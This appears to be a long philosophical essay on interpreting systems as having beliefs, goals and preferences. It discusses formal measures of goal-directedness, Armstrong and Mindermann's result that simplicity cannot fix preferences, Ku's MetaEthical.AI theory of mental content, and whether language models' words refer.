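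Computing time causes a further difficulty. The description "it wants to win at Go" is short, but nobody can work out the best moves from it. If we ignore computing time, a device description can include a general-purpose planner, a program that finds the best action for any goal. The device description of an agent is then longer than the agent description by at most the length of that planner, however complicated the agent's behaviour. If we count computing time but exclude the time agent descriptions need for planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by counting the length of each goal twice. This correction is reasonable but somewhat arbitrary, and it could determine whether a borderline case counts as an agent.

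### What an internal state could be a belief about

A system may also have internal states that we could interpret as beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when such an interpretation is consistent. They start with a machine that changes state whenever it receives an input. An interpretation assigns to each state y a probability ψ(h | y) for every hypothesis h about the hidden source of the inputs. It also includes a model, which gives the probability φ(s | h) of an input s if h is true. Whenever the input s can take the machine from state y to state y′, the interpretation must satisfy:

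ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) = P(s | y) ψ(h | y′)

On this interpretation, P(s | y) is the probability the machine gives the input before receiving it. The equation is Bayes' rule, so the beliefs we assign to the new state must be the ones a rational thinker would have after receiving the input.

One of their examples is a machine that keeps two tallies, one for each kind of input. Call the inputs heads and tails, start both tallies at 1 and suppose that the machine receives five heads and three tails. The tallies are now 6 and 4. At least two interpretations are consistent:

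- The machine thinks that the inputs come from a coin that could have had any bias. It now gives heads a probability of 6/10, or 0.6.
- The machine thinks that the coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time. The two extra heads favour 75% by 3², or nine to one, so it now gives heads a probability of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7.

The same machine in the same state therefore assigns heads a probability of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the interpretation. Its workings also don't imply that the inputs come from a coin.

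Consistency excludes some interpretations. For example, if every input could take a finite machine from any state to any other, the only consistent interpretations would assign it the same beliefs in every state. But Virgo and colleagues leave out the machine's real surroundings, because a thinker can have consistent beliefs that are false. They allow that a wider context, such as what a designer intended or what evolution selected for, might favour one interpretation. Causal and teleological theorists use these facts to fix content.

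The tally machine does nothing with its beliefs, so its behaviour gives no further evidence. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) extends the test to systems that act. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state of its environment. An interpretation passes the test if the system's physical dynamics are consistent with the system having certain beliefs and acting optimally on them towards a goal. Passing does not show that the interpretation is useful or that it predicts the system better than physics does.

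### A goal for every behaviour

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider only how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, not its internal states. They interpret the system as if it believed it was in a certain environment and wanted a certain event to happen at least once. An attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour would make the event as likely as possible in the environment it supposedly believes it is in, whatever its real environment.

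Whether an attribution makes a system's behaviour optimal is a very weak test of that attribution. McGregor and colleagues prove that for any system whose behaviour is not random, there is an attribution on which that behaviour is the only optimal one. For example, we can say the system believes it will lose all hope of success if it ever does anything other than what it actually does. A stone could then count as believing that it will fail unless it falls. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution would ever be a fruitful explanation, but their theory does not yet explain what makes one attribution better than another. They suspect it depends on the limits on what a system can compute.

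One attribution of content can be a better explanation than another partly because it is shorter. An attribution that has to list everything the system does is about as long as a description of its behaviour that mentions no beliefs or goals. A goal such as reaching a magenta balloon can be much shorter to state than the behaviour it predicts.

Their theory also implies that we cannot settle a system's beliefs before its goals. Suppose a robot wants to succeed at least once. With probability 0.9, it succeeds straight away and enters room X, where action A would bring another success. Otherwise it fails and enters room Y, where it needs action B to succeed. The rooms look the same. The robot should choose B, because its choice matters only if it has not yet succeeded. We can explain this choice by saying either that the robot is certain it is in room Y, or that it thinks it is probably in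 room X but does not care about a second success.

Like theories that equate content with intensions, this one cannot distinguish the belief that there are seven biscuits in a jar from the belief that the square of their number is 49. McGregor and colleagues think such distinctions would help explain patterns of delay and error, so the data would have to include how long a system takes and what mistakes it makes.

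### Measuring how far a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much a goal helps to predict a system's actions. They use a causal model, in which they choose one variable as the decision and another as the target. In their example, a mouse sees some cheese on its left or its right, each half the time, and runs towards it with a probability of 0.8. The calculation has these steps:

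1. Take the direction the mouse runs in as the decision, and whether it gets the cheese as the target.
2. For each level of success a mouse could have, find the way of behaving that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This allows for mice that want cheese but often make mistakes.
3. Find which of these predicts the real mouse best.
4. Subtract the score of someone who guesses the direction at random.

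The best model here also runs towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8, so the score in bits is:

0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.28

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and get 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit, or 0.69 on their scale, and one that runs at random scores 0. The score is the number of bits per decision saved in predicting the mouse by assuming it has the goal. It therefore measures prediction and subtracts nothing for the information needed to state the goal.

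When nobody knows the goal, they take the highest score that any goal concerning the target would get. Complicated goals are not penalised, so if the target could include the system's own actions, some goal would fit any behaviour perfectly. They therefore choose targets that exclude those actions. The score depends heavily on the choice of target, and they warn that a low score may only mean that nobody thought of the right one.

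Their measure also tends to favour nearby targets over distant ones. Suppose a mouse presses a lever that drops food into a bowl, and the lever affects the mouse's health only through the food. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score for food in the bowl is then at least as high as the score for health. The score alone can therefore never show that the mouse wants health and not just food in the bowl. Causal theorists have similar difficulty explaining why a thought is about a horse and not about the pattern of light on the retina.

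One remedy is to intervene, for example by replacing the food with pellets that look the same but do not nourish. A mouse that can tell the difference and wants to be healthy should then stop pressing the lever. The measure covers only the circumstances in which the researchers run the system, but they suggest that changing those circumstances might separate real goals from those that merely happen to fit the behavior.

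A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. The measure shows that the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese, but not whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving this mouse a negative score instead. That would distinguish the two mice only if we assume that a mouse does not systematically act against its own goals.

### The same behaviour, opposite preferences

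*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much depends on such assumptions. It models a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R measures how much she values each action in each situation, and the planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what she does in each situation. A pair fits her policy π if p(R) = π.

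Suppose Anna drinks tea on weekdays and coffee at weekends. The natural explanation might be that she prefers coffee every day but drinks tea on weekdays out of habit. The three pairs in the table fit her behaviour just as well.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rational: always does what has the highest reward | 1 for whatever Anna actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational: always does what has the lowest reward | −1 for whatever Anna actually does, 0 for anything else |
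| Indifferent: does what Anna does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

On these interpretations, Anna wants to do exactly what she does, wants to do anything but that, or wants nothing. We can also reverse the natural explanation, so that Anna prefers tea every day but chooses the drink she likes less whenever habit does not decide for her. She therefore has coffee at weekends, while on weekdays habit gives her tea, the drink she likes. In general, if a planner and a reward together fit someone's behaviour, so does the pair that reverses both.

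More observations of Anna cannot help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and every pair that fits predicts all of that behavior. The hope is that simplicity will exclude the odd pairs, as it excludes many strange theories in science.

They argue that it will not. Let K be the length of the shortest program that produces something, so that K(p, R) measures the simplicity of a pair. Given any pair that fits, a short program can work out Anna's policy by applying the planner to the reward. From the policy, another short program can construct each pair in the table. The rational planner with its tailor-made reward, for example, only needs an instruction to give 1 to whatever the policy recommends. If the language is reasonable, these steps add only a small number of bits, c, and so:

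K(any pair in the table) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c

Therefore, no explanation of Anna can be much simpler than the ones in the table. Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs, so we also cannot tell from simplicity whether she prefers coffee or tea.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less rigorously, that the natural explanation is longer than the odd ones, which they call a conjecture. A realistic account of a person has to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that treats this effect as a bias has to state its strength in each case, and people's behaviour alone does not show whether it is a bias or a strange preference. The conjecture is plausible, but the negative result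 does not depend on it, because simplicity fails to pick out the natural explanation even if the odd ones are only equally simple.

Other measures of simplicity are not obviously better. Counting computing time leaves the indifferent planner as attractive as before, since running it takes about as long as running the policy. Counting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward's, would favor the pairs in the table where that part is trivial. Choosing a language in which the natural explanation is a single character would require already knowing which explanation is the natural one.

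The invented sensor case relied on the same sort of assumption. The hypothesis that the state is about the reading predicted the behaviour badly only because we assumed that the system uses its information sensibly. If the state is about the reading but the system perversely ignores a reading it has just raised, we should expect it to discount that reading.

### What could exclude the perverse explanations

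Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that people rely on normative assumptions about what counts as roughly rational and which preferences are likely. They point out that people routinely judge what others want and often agree, which simplicity could not explain. One such assumption, that people choose better options more often than worse ones, excludes the planner that always does the worst thing. But real mistakes are systematic. If a gambler always overestimates his chances, an observer who makes only this assumption may conclude that he likes losing money. Researchers can adjust the planner to fit the person's behaviour, but they still need the assumption as a starting point.

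Charity is an assumption of this kind, and interpretationists have long relied on it. It has to include more than consistency, because the rational planner in the table is consistent and never makes a mistake by its own standards. That interpretation is odd because it has Anna value each of her actions for its own sake. Lewis and Williams can exclude it, since they also count odd basic desires against an interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore does not refute interpretationism, but it does refute the more ambitious idea that prediction and simplicity could replace charity, at least if the data consist only of behaviour.

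Another reply is to look inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the tens. Her call fits both explanations, although they give her opposite preferences.

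If we found that Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 0.5, that would show she is after the money. If we found that she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below 0.5, that would show she is after Bob. We could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that we use normative assumptions to interpret that behaviour too.

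Evidence about the mechanism is valuable because the explanations differ in what they predict about it. A pair that only restates Alice's policy predicts nothing about the steps she takes to reach a decision. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the procedure reveals her preferences only if a quantity labelled "chance of winning" really stands for her chance of winning. Nobody has labelled the states of a human brain, so this reply to a problem about content presupposes an account of what gives inner states their content.

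The circle may not be vicious if we interpret the inner states and the behaviour together. Millhouse (2021) proposes that we judge an interpretation by how difficult it is to map the physical system faithfully onto the pattern in question. If the system really has the pattern, a short program can compute the mapping. Suppose that over thousands of hands, one quantity in Alice's brain rises with the strength of her cards and does not depend on how Bob behaves. A short rule can then translate it into her chance of winning, whereas translating it into the weather in Peru would require a new exception for nearly every hand. The rule is short because the quantity has a stable causal connection with the cards, so here the best explanation and the causal theory assign the same content.

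Even a complete account of how Alice's brain produces her choices is compatible with opposite descriptions of what she wants. If a number in her brain rises with the money she expects and she chooses whatever makes it highest, we can call the number a reward that she maximises or a penalty that she perversely maximises. The most natural answer is that part of what makes a state a desire for money is that it leads people to try to get money. On this view, calling the state an aversion and adding a planner that seeks what she is averse to would only change the words. This answer rules out a person who always acts against all her desires, but it still allows for a smoker who wants to stop and lights another cigarette. An interpreter still needs assumptions about what it makes sense for him to want in order to decide which of his states are desires and which are failures.

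## MetaEthical.AI and the question of whose explanation counts

Few interpretationists have stated their rules of interpretation precisely enough for a machine to apply them. Ku has tried to do so in MetaEthical.AI, a program she introduced in 2019 in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. The program defines a goal for an AI meant to act on people's values. The definition has to specify which brain states are values and what they are about, so it includes a theory of mental content.

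Ku assumes unlimited computing power and imagines an oracle that supplies a complete, low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. Lewis's interpreter of Karl also starts with all the physical facts, and both Ku and Lewis aim to say how those facts determine what someone believes. The program might be a correct account of what it is for Karl to believe something, even though nobody could use it to find out what he believes.

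The program first looks for a structure of beliefs and preferences in the brain, which Ku calls the syntax of the brain's mental content, and then works out what the parts of that structure are about.

### Finding a decision algorithm in a brain

A causal model describes a brain as a series of physical states. A decision algorithm describes the same brain in terms of preferences and credences, which are degrees of belief. An implementation function, f, connects the two by assigning a decision state to each brain state. According to Ku's outline of the theory, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, two routes from a brain state to a decision event must always lead to the same result. If T(b) is the state that follows brain state b, and D(d) is what the algorithm does next in decision state d, the requirement is roughly:

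f(T(b)) = D(f(b))

We can let the brain run and then translate, or translate first and then run the algorithm. The table shows an invented brain that meets the requirement. Its states 5 and 6 translate as taking an umbrella and leaving it at home.

| Brain state | Next brain state | Decision state | What the algorithm does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | expects rain, wants to stay dry | takes the umbrella |
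| 2 | 5 | expects rain, wants to stay dry | takes the umbrella |
| 3 | 6 | expects sun, wants to travel light | leaves the umbrella |
| 4 | 6 | expects sun, wants to travel light | leaves the umbrella |

If we had translated state 2 as expecting sun, the routes would have led to different results. The brain would have gone from 2 to 5 and taken the umbrella, while the algorithm would have left it at home.

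Ku took this part of the theory from Chalmers, who was answering Putnam's 1988 argument that any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every simple program. A rock passes through a series of slightly different physical states, so we can label the first with the program's first state, the second with its second, and so on. Chalmers replied that the labels must also be right about what the rock would have done if it had started in a different state or received a different input. Ku likewise considers a brain's responses to all possible inputs, which excludes labels we invent after the event.

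Many algorithms may still fit a given brain. Ku prefers those that do best on the following criteria:

- The algorithm greatly compresses the brain's transition function, which is the rule that takes each brain state to the next.
- Its credences obey the laws of probability and agree with the causal models that the brain itself represents.
- It chooses suitable means to its ends, both when it decides what to do and when it decides what to value or how to decide.
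- It is "ambitious", meaning that it explains as much of the brain as possible.

Without the last of these, an algorithm that covered only the knee-jerk reflex might win, since it would be short and never irrational.

Ku calls the demand for rationality charity, but it is thinner than Lewis's or Williams's. In the outline it consists of coherence and a sensible choice of means, so it does not count odd basic desires against an interpretation. This matters because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity cannot identify a person's preferences from her behaviour, and someone who values doing exactly what she does, for its own sake, is coherent. Ku's best defence is that she compresses the brain's inner workings as well as its behaviour. If Anna's brain compares how two drinks taste before it chooses one, an algorithm that compares tastes will match those steps, while one that simply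 values each of her actions will not. This probably excludes the crudest perverse interpretations, though nobody has proved that it excludes them all.

### Building content from sense data

The second stage begins with sense data, which for Russell were the things we are directly aware of, such as a patch of colour. In Ku's theory they are the brain's sensory states, and each "primitively" refers to its own occurrence. All other content consists of logical and causal combinations of these.

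Suppose Anna is looking at a tomato and holding it. Call the sensory state that results from looking s₁ and the one that results from touching s₂. Her brain can combine them in several ways:

- "s₁ and s₂ are both occurring" is a logical combination.
- "the cause of s₁" is a causal one.
- "the common cause of s₁ and s₂, if it has only one" is both.

The last of these has an intension, a function that takes each possible world to whatever causes both states there. The cause is the tomato in the actual world and an electrode in a world where a surgeon is stimulating Anna's brain. Ku holds that the function stays the same whatever Anna's surroundings are actually like. She calls the view neo-descriptivism and refers readers to Chalmers's two-dimensional semantics. She argues that such an intension is suited to explaining behaviour because it works through processes inside the brain. Explaining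 what a brain does by what its states refer to outside it might look like "spooky action at a distance".

Ku supports the view with Quine's example of creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys. But the example doesn't show that the extra ingredient in meaning is independent of the thinker's surroundings, so an externalist about content can accept everything Quine said about it.

Using two senses helps with Fodor's worry that a thought might turn out to be about the pattern on the retina. The retinal pattern causes s₁ but not s₂, so it is not their common cause. The gardener who grew the tomato helped cause both, but if we hold the tomato fixed, changes in the gardener make no difference to how it looks or feels. We can therefore exclude the gardener by requiring the nearest common cause. This requirement does not separate the tomato from its surface or from a brief temporal slice of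 it.

So far, everything is stated in the brain's own terms. Ku also needs referents, because she wants to compare what different people want. Anna and Ben have different sensory states, so a preference of Anna's that mentions s₁ has nothing obvious in common with one of Ben's. The program first works out what each person would value after reasoning better by their own standards, and states this in that person's own mental expressions. It then replaces those expressions with the things in the world they refer to. If Anna and Ben both want strawberries, their preferences now concern the same thing, and the program can combine them into a single goal.

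### How much of the program anyone can run

A reader of Ku's introduction doubted whether anyone knew how to carry out steps such as finding the values of a person's "rational self". Ku answered that the only uncomputable part she knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. She needs something like it to measure compression. No program can compute it in every case, because shorter candidates may still be running and there is no general way to tell whether they will finish. Ku suggested using a finite approximation.

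She described the rest as computable in principle, though its complexity might be "super-duper exponentially exponential". A human brain has tens of billions of neurons, but even ten neurons that are each on or off have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, joint states. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways, more than 10³⁰⁸, to assign one of two decision states to every joint state, and a search would have to consider these for every algorithm.

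Ku wrote the code in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory, partly so that a computer could check it for mistakes. In the comments on her introduction, she estimated that about 42% of the procedures had an automated test. These were generally the easier procedures, and the tests used simple cases. The tests uncovered bugs, most of which she considered minor, and she expected any remaining ones to be minor too. Such tests can show that a procedure does what its author intended, but no test has checked whether the theory assigns the right beliefs to anybody, because that would require a complete causal model of a brain, which nobody has.

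### The thermostat and the wireheaded human

In 2021 Ku posted a talk on the theory, and a commenter questioned its starting point, suggesting that preferences be treated as parts of our model of a person rather than as something to read off the person's brain. An AI could then learn them from many kinds of evidence about people, and would need to predict only the things people ordinarily care about. Ku replied that an AI might well have to rely on such evidence in practice, but that it should have an accurate concept of what it was approximating. On her view, a physical state that plays the right role is a real belief or desire.

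The commenter asked what that role could be, since people's desires are mostly about the world, not their own brains. One example was the thermostat whose spring is the same whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Another was a "wireheaded" human, whose brain receives pleasure directly through a wire. A superintelligence that first came across this person might conclude that people value pleasurable brain states. If it had first come across people in the environment where they evolved, whose brains would be much the same but connected to different things, it might have concluded that they value nutritious food or healthy babies.

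Philosophers who define mental states by their roles disagree about how far a role extends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes functionalism as defining a state by its causal relations to stimulation, behaviour and other mental states, whatever the state is made of. This definition leaves open whether "stimulation" means an impulse in the optic nerve or a strawberry on a plate. Gilbert Harman argued that roles extend into the environment, while in Ku's account they end at the nerves.

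She replied to the commenter that the simplest systems with beliefs and desires refer only to their own sensory states. For a more complex system, external reference "is earned" when the system reasons in such a way that content like "the cause of this and that sensory state" explains its dynamics and behaviour better than "this sensory state" does. The system does not refer to external things just by having states with different external causes. Her example of such reasoning was reasoning that follows the axioms of Judea Pearl's causal models, and she applied the point to desires as well as beliefs.

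The thermostat does not refer to the room, because it responds to a match held to the spring as it would to a warm room, and nothing in it distinguishes the two. So Ku can say that neither thermostat has a goal about the room's temperature. But we can still ask whether the goal is for the spring to bend or to straighten. Closing the switch makes the spring straighten if the switch controls a heater and bend further if it controls an air conditioner. Even a goal about the device's own state seems to depend on the wiring, so the commenter's point still holds against Ku's reply in this simple case.

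It is less effective against a brain, because a brain has expectations about what its actions will do. Suppose a more sophisticated device represents that closing the switch will warm the spring, and closes it for that reason. If an electrician then connects the switch to an air conditioner, the device still has the same goal but now has a false belief about how to achieve it. The wiring affects whether it succeeds. Ku's requirement that an algorithm's credences agree with the causal models it represents fits this answer well. The thermostat is probably too simple to have desires at all.

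Ku's interpreter would judge the wireheaded human by how the brain would respond to every possible input, including an offer to remove the wire, and not by what the person happens to be doing when the superintelligence arrives. So if the two brains really are the same, they will get the same interpretation. Suppose Anna loves strawberries, and someone explains the wire to her and offers her the taste without the fruit. If she wants only a certain sensory state, she has no reason to refuse. If she refuses and goes to buy strawberries instead, a desire for "the usual cause of this taste" explains her choice better than a desire for "this taste".

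A refusal is not conclusive, since she may only be afraid of surgery. In a harder version of the commenter's case, the wire has been in place since birth, so the usual cause of the taste is a current in the wire. Anna and her wired duplicate share an intension, but the program will interpret Anna's preference as one for strawberries and the duplicate's as one for electric current. A causal theorist would expect that difference too.

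### Better for whom?

The commenter denied holding a causal theory of reference and asked for whom "the cause of this and that sensory state" would be the better explanation. In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a demon that knows the position and momentum of every particle. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the demon can predict which button a person will press, and every movement inside her brain, without thinking about what she believes or wants.

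The demon cannot always truthfully tell someone what she will do, but this does not show that it needs a psychology of beliefs and desires. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if the demon had to reveal its prediction to a device that acts against any prediction it receives. A stubborn person with two buttons would be such a device. Let r(a) be the button she presses after the demon announces a. The announcement is true only if r(a) = a, but r(left) = right and r(right) = left, so no announcement can be true. The demon can still work out from physics how she would react to each announcement, and if it keeps quiet, the problem does not arise.

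Dennett answered in *True Believers* that the demon would miss a real pattern in what people do, whether or not it needed that pattern. He imagines Martians who predict a stockbroker's movements from physics alone. In another of his stories, a Martian and an Earthling hear a woman answer a telephone call from her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour. She asks him to buy wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after an immense calculation about particles, and the Earthling's success without such a calculation looks like magic to him. Dennett thought the Martians could hardly avoid treating one another as believers, since they too make predictions and discuss them.

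Compression makes the reply more precise. Even a demon with no use for shorter descriptions could check that an algorithm with credences and preferences describes Anna's brain more briefly than a list of the brain's transitions does.

But a brain may contain several such patterns, and a neuroscientist's model of brain regions might compress Anna's brain better than any account of her beliefs. *the artificial intentional stance*, an essay on how an AI could learn to see people as having beliefs and desires, argues that training for prediction would not teach an AI the human way of doing this, because it would only lead back to whatever model of the world the AI already finds best. Selecting for efficiency would not be enough either, because people's own psychological theories have changed over history, so more than one must be workable. The human way of seeing people also extends to everything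 around them. When you think that you want to eat a strawberry, "eat" and "strawberry" belong to the same everyday picture as "you" and "want", and you are not modelling the fruit's chemistry. The essay concludes that an AI would have to learn from people how people interpret one another.

Ku considers only descriptions that have the form of a decision algorithm, which excludes the neuroscientist's model by definition. To that extent, she has decided in advance whose kind of explanation counts. This seems harmless, because a question about Anna's beliefs is about one kind of pattern in her, as a question about her blood group is about another. The question about her beliefs can have an objective answer even if a demon would never think to ask it.

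How to weight Ku's criteria against each other is a harder problem. Suppose Anna goes back for her keys every Monday. She may be forgetful, or she may want one more look at the house. The first interpretation makes her less rational, and the second adds a desire, which makes the explanation less compressed. Which is better may therefore depend on how much weight rationality gets relative to compression. Evidence about her brain will often favour one interpretation whatever the weights. Where it does not, two observers who use different weights can reach different answers, and the physical facts do not determine who is right. Content is relative to the choice of weights only in these cases.

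The commenter wanted to tell a demon, in effect, to "model me according to my own standards for intentionality". Taken literally, this is circular, because the demon has to interpret a person before it knows her standards. It could start with a rough interpretation, use that to find her standards, reinterpret her by them and repeat until nothing changes. But different starting points might lead to different results. A person's standards may also lead the demon to misinterpret her. If Anna is convinced that nobody ever acts out of envy, a demon using her standards will never interpret her as envious, even if she is.

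Ku has suggested a similar check on her own theory. One could use the program to determine what people mean by "ought", compare the result with the theory of ethics that somebody had given the AI, and then do the same for "belief". A match would be reassuring, but a mistaken theory of content might also produce a mistaken account of what people mean by "belief", and so pass the check anyway.

Others think the demon shows that there is no fact for an interpretation to get right. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) argues that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent. A reader replied that the same is true of whether anything is anything. If so, beliefs are as real as rocks and tables, and the argument gives no special reason to doubt them. A sceptic needs to show that interpretation depends on the observer in some way that ordinary description does not,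 and the choice of weights is a better example of this than the demon.

### Realism about content and its alternatives

Ku calls herself a functionalist or reductionist and contrasts this with eliminativism, the view that there are no such things as beliefs. In a discussion of consciousness, she argued that reductionism adds nothing to the physical world and only allows new names for combinations of what is already there. She also thought it more charitable, since we need a strong reason to interpret people as nearly always wrong about their minds if we can interpret them as often right. Both arguments also favour saying that people have beliefs, but neither shows which beliefs they have.

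Frances Egan takes a more deflationary view, regarding content as an "explanatory gloss" on a theory that can be stated without it. For example, part of the visual system computes a mathematical function that finds sharp changes in light intensity. In our surroundings, these changes usually occur at the edges of objects, so a theorist adds that the system represents edges. In a world where only shadows produced such changes, the same mechanism would compute the same function, but a theorist there would say that it represents shadows. The gloss connects the computation with the ability to see, so it is not arbitrary, but it depends on what the theorist wants to explain.

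Ku can object that content does more than this. If we know that a system's state is about the cause of a sensor reading, we can predict how the system will respond to new kinds of interference without knowing how it works in detail. Egan can answer that a full statement of the function the system computes already implies these predictions. She is right about that, just as the demon is right about the particles. But they can still disagree about whether a shorter description that covers new cases is part of the science or only a commentary on it. Since scientists rarely know the full function and have to guess how a system will behave in new cases, there is a good case for counting the shorter description as part of the science.

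Nicholas Shea defends a realist alternative in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), where he holds that contents explain how a system succeeds at something that evolution, learning or its own survival has made it good at. Anna gets strawberries by many different routes, and her success is no accident, because some of her inner states vary with where the strawberries are and she uses those states to guide her. A demon could predict each of her trips separately and never mention what they have in common. Shea agrees with Ku that this is a fact about the system, not its observer. Unlike Ku, he makes content depend on the system's surroundings and partly on its past, since strawberries and a history of getting them are part of what he wants to explain.

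Chalmers allows for both kinds of explanation. He has long argued that a thought has more than one kind of content, and that different kinds explain different things. Narrow content explains why duplicates such as Oscar and his twin move in the same way, and wide content explains what they end up with. On this pluralist view, the commenter should ask what an explanation explains before asking whom it is better for. This resolves the puzzle about the thermostats. Their springs have the same effect on the switch, and their surroundings explain why only one room stays at 20 degrees. Ku's theory fits this view more easily than her side of the exchange suggests, because she uses intensions to describe a brain's reasoning and referents to compare what people want.

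### Sense data and the word "cause"

Theories that start from sense data have a poor reputation because philosophers came to doubt that private objects, such as red patches, stand between a person and the tomato she sees. This objection does not affect Ku, since her sense data are only brain states, which a functionalist already accepts. An infant who sees a tomato also need not think about its own sensory states, as long as those states play their role.

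A more serious question is why a sensory state should refer to itself. Ku calls this reference primitive, meaning that her theory does not derive it from anything more basic. Neander would say instead that the state represents what it has the function of being caused by, which for some states may be something round and red. Self-reference has the advantage of needing no evolutionary history, so Swampman's states would have it too. It also makes mistakes impossible at the lowest level, because a state that refers to its own occurrence always has something to refer to. Mistakes are possible only once the brain expects something of the cause, for example that it will taste like a tomato.

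Each sensory state happens only once, which raises a further difficulty. If Anna's thought is about the cause of *this* one, she can think that yesterday's tomato looked similar only if her brain also treats the two states as the same type. The first stage of the program could supply the types, since it groups brain states by their effects on her reasoning. But then a sensory state's role in the whole system already helps give it content, and "this sensory state" is less primitive than it sounds.

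It is also doubtful whether sense data, logic and causation are enough to build every concept. In 1928 Rudolf Carnap tried to construct the language of science from elementary experiences and logic. Quine objected in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that Carnap never showed how to translate a statement such as "quality q is at point x, y, z at time t", because nothing in the basic language corresponded to "is at". Unlike Carnap, Ku can also use causation, so place might be defined by what affects what, with things being close together if they can quickly interact. Thoughts about numbers may need only logic. But a complete set of definitions would be an enormous achievement, and it is a bold empirical guess that a brain contains them all in some form.

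Causation also protects Ku from Newman's objection that almost anything has a given structure. The common cause of s₁ and s₂ has to cause them, and a spoon in another country does not. But this protection depends on the brain's arrows standing for causation and not for some other relation with the same form. Ku's test is whether the brain reasons in accordance with Pearl's axioms. Write Yₓ for the value that Y would have if somebody set X to x. Two of the axioms are:

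- *Effectiveness.* If somebody sets X to x, then X has the value x.
- *Composition.* If setting X to x would give W the value w, then also setting W to w changes nothing else. In symbols, if Wₓ = w, then Yₓ,w = Yₓ.

Nothing in these rules is specifically causal. For example, if a list of definitions says that a is 2, b is twice a, and c is b plus 1, then b is 4 and c is 5. If you replace the definition of a with 3, b becomes 6 and c becomes 7. If you also replace the definition of b with 6, c is still 7, as composition requires. Someone who reasoned in accordance with the axioms might therefore be thinking about definitions, which don't cause anything.

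The obvious difference is that Anna can act on her arrows, for example by squeezing the tomato to change how it feels. As with the system that flips switches, her success is a good reason to interpret the arrows as standing for causation. But that success depends on her surroundings, and Ku wanted intensions that do not. Ku could appeal instead to causal relations inside the brain. Anna's decision to imagine a tomato causes an image of one, and her brain can learn to predict this without outside help. A brain in a vat would have such relations too, so a concept of cause that got its content from them would still be narrow.

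Ku's use of the word "cause" in the theory is therefore not circular. The causal facts about the brain come from the oracle's model, and they hold whether or not Anna has a concept of causation. But the theory does depend on how the oracle divided the world into variables. In the first version, Ku assumes that somebody has supplied an ontology, a list of the kinds of things there are. If the model has a variable for the tomato, Anna's thought has an obvious referent. A low-level model has variables only for something like particles, so the program must choose among the many collections of them that would cause s₁ and s₂.

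The division into outcomes also affects what the program would recommend. A reader pointed out that treating two outcomes as one changes the distances between people's rankings, and so may change the compromise between them. Suppose Anna ranks red tomatoes first, yellow tomatoes second and strawberries last, while Ben ranks strawberries first. Their rankings of strawberries differ by two places if red and yellow tomatoes count as different outcomes, and by one place if they don't. Lewis would look for an answer in the natural divisions of the world, while the commenter would presumably look at how Anna and Ben themselves divide it.

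## Do the words of language models refer?

Ku's theory starts from sensory states caused by tomatoes and other outside things. A language model trained only on text has nothing comparable. It is a program that has learned from a huge collection of human writing which words tend to follow which, and it uses this to produce new text. It can produce the sentence "Apples are fruits" without ever having seen or tasted an apple, which raises the question of whether its word "apples" refers to apples.

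A language model's words might refer to things even if the model itself never means anything by them. Philosophers distinguish what a speaker refers to from what her words refer to. Suppose Anna sees Smith in the distance, takes him for Jones and says "Jones is raking the leaves". She may be trying to talk about the man she sees, but the name "Jones" still refers to Jones.

### Text with a history

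A common argument that the words of language models do not refer is that a model receives only strings of symbols, and the way symbols are arranged does not determine what they stand for. In a related argument, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that eavesdrops on people on land. It might learn to use "coconut" exactly as those people do, but Bender and Koller held that it would not know what the word means, because it could never connect the word with coconuts.

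In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) answer the argument about symbols with two cases. In the first, ants at a picnic happen to leave tracks in the sand that look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The tracks are not about anyone, but Luke's message is a false claim about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this.

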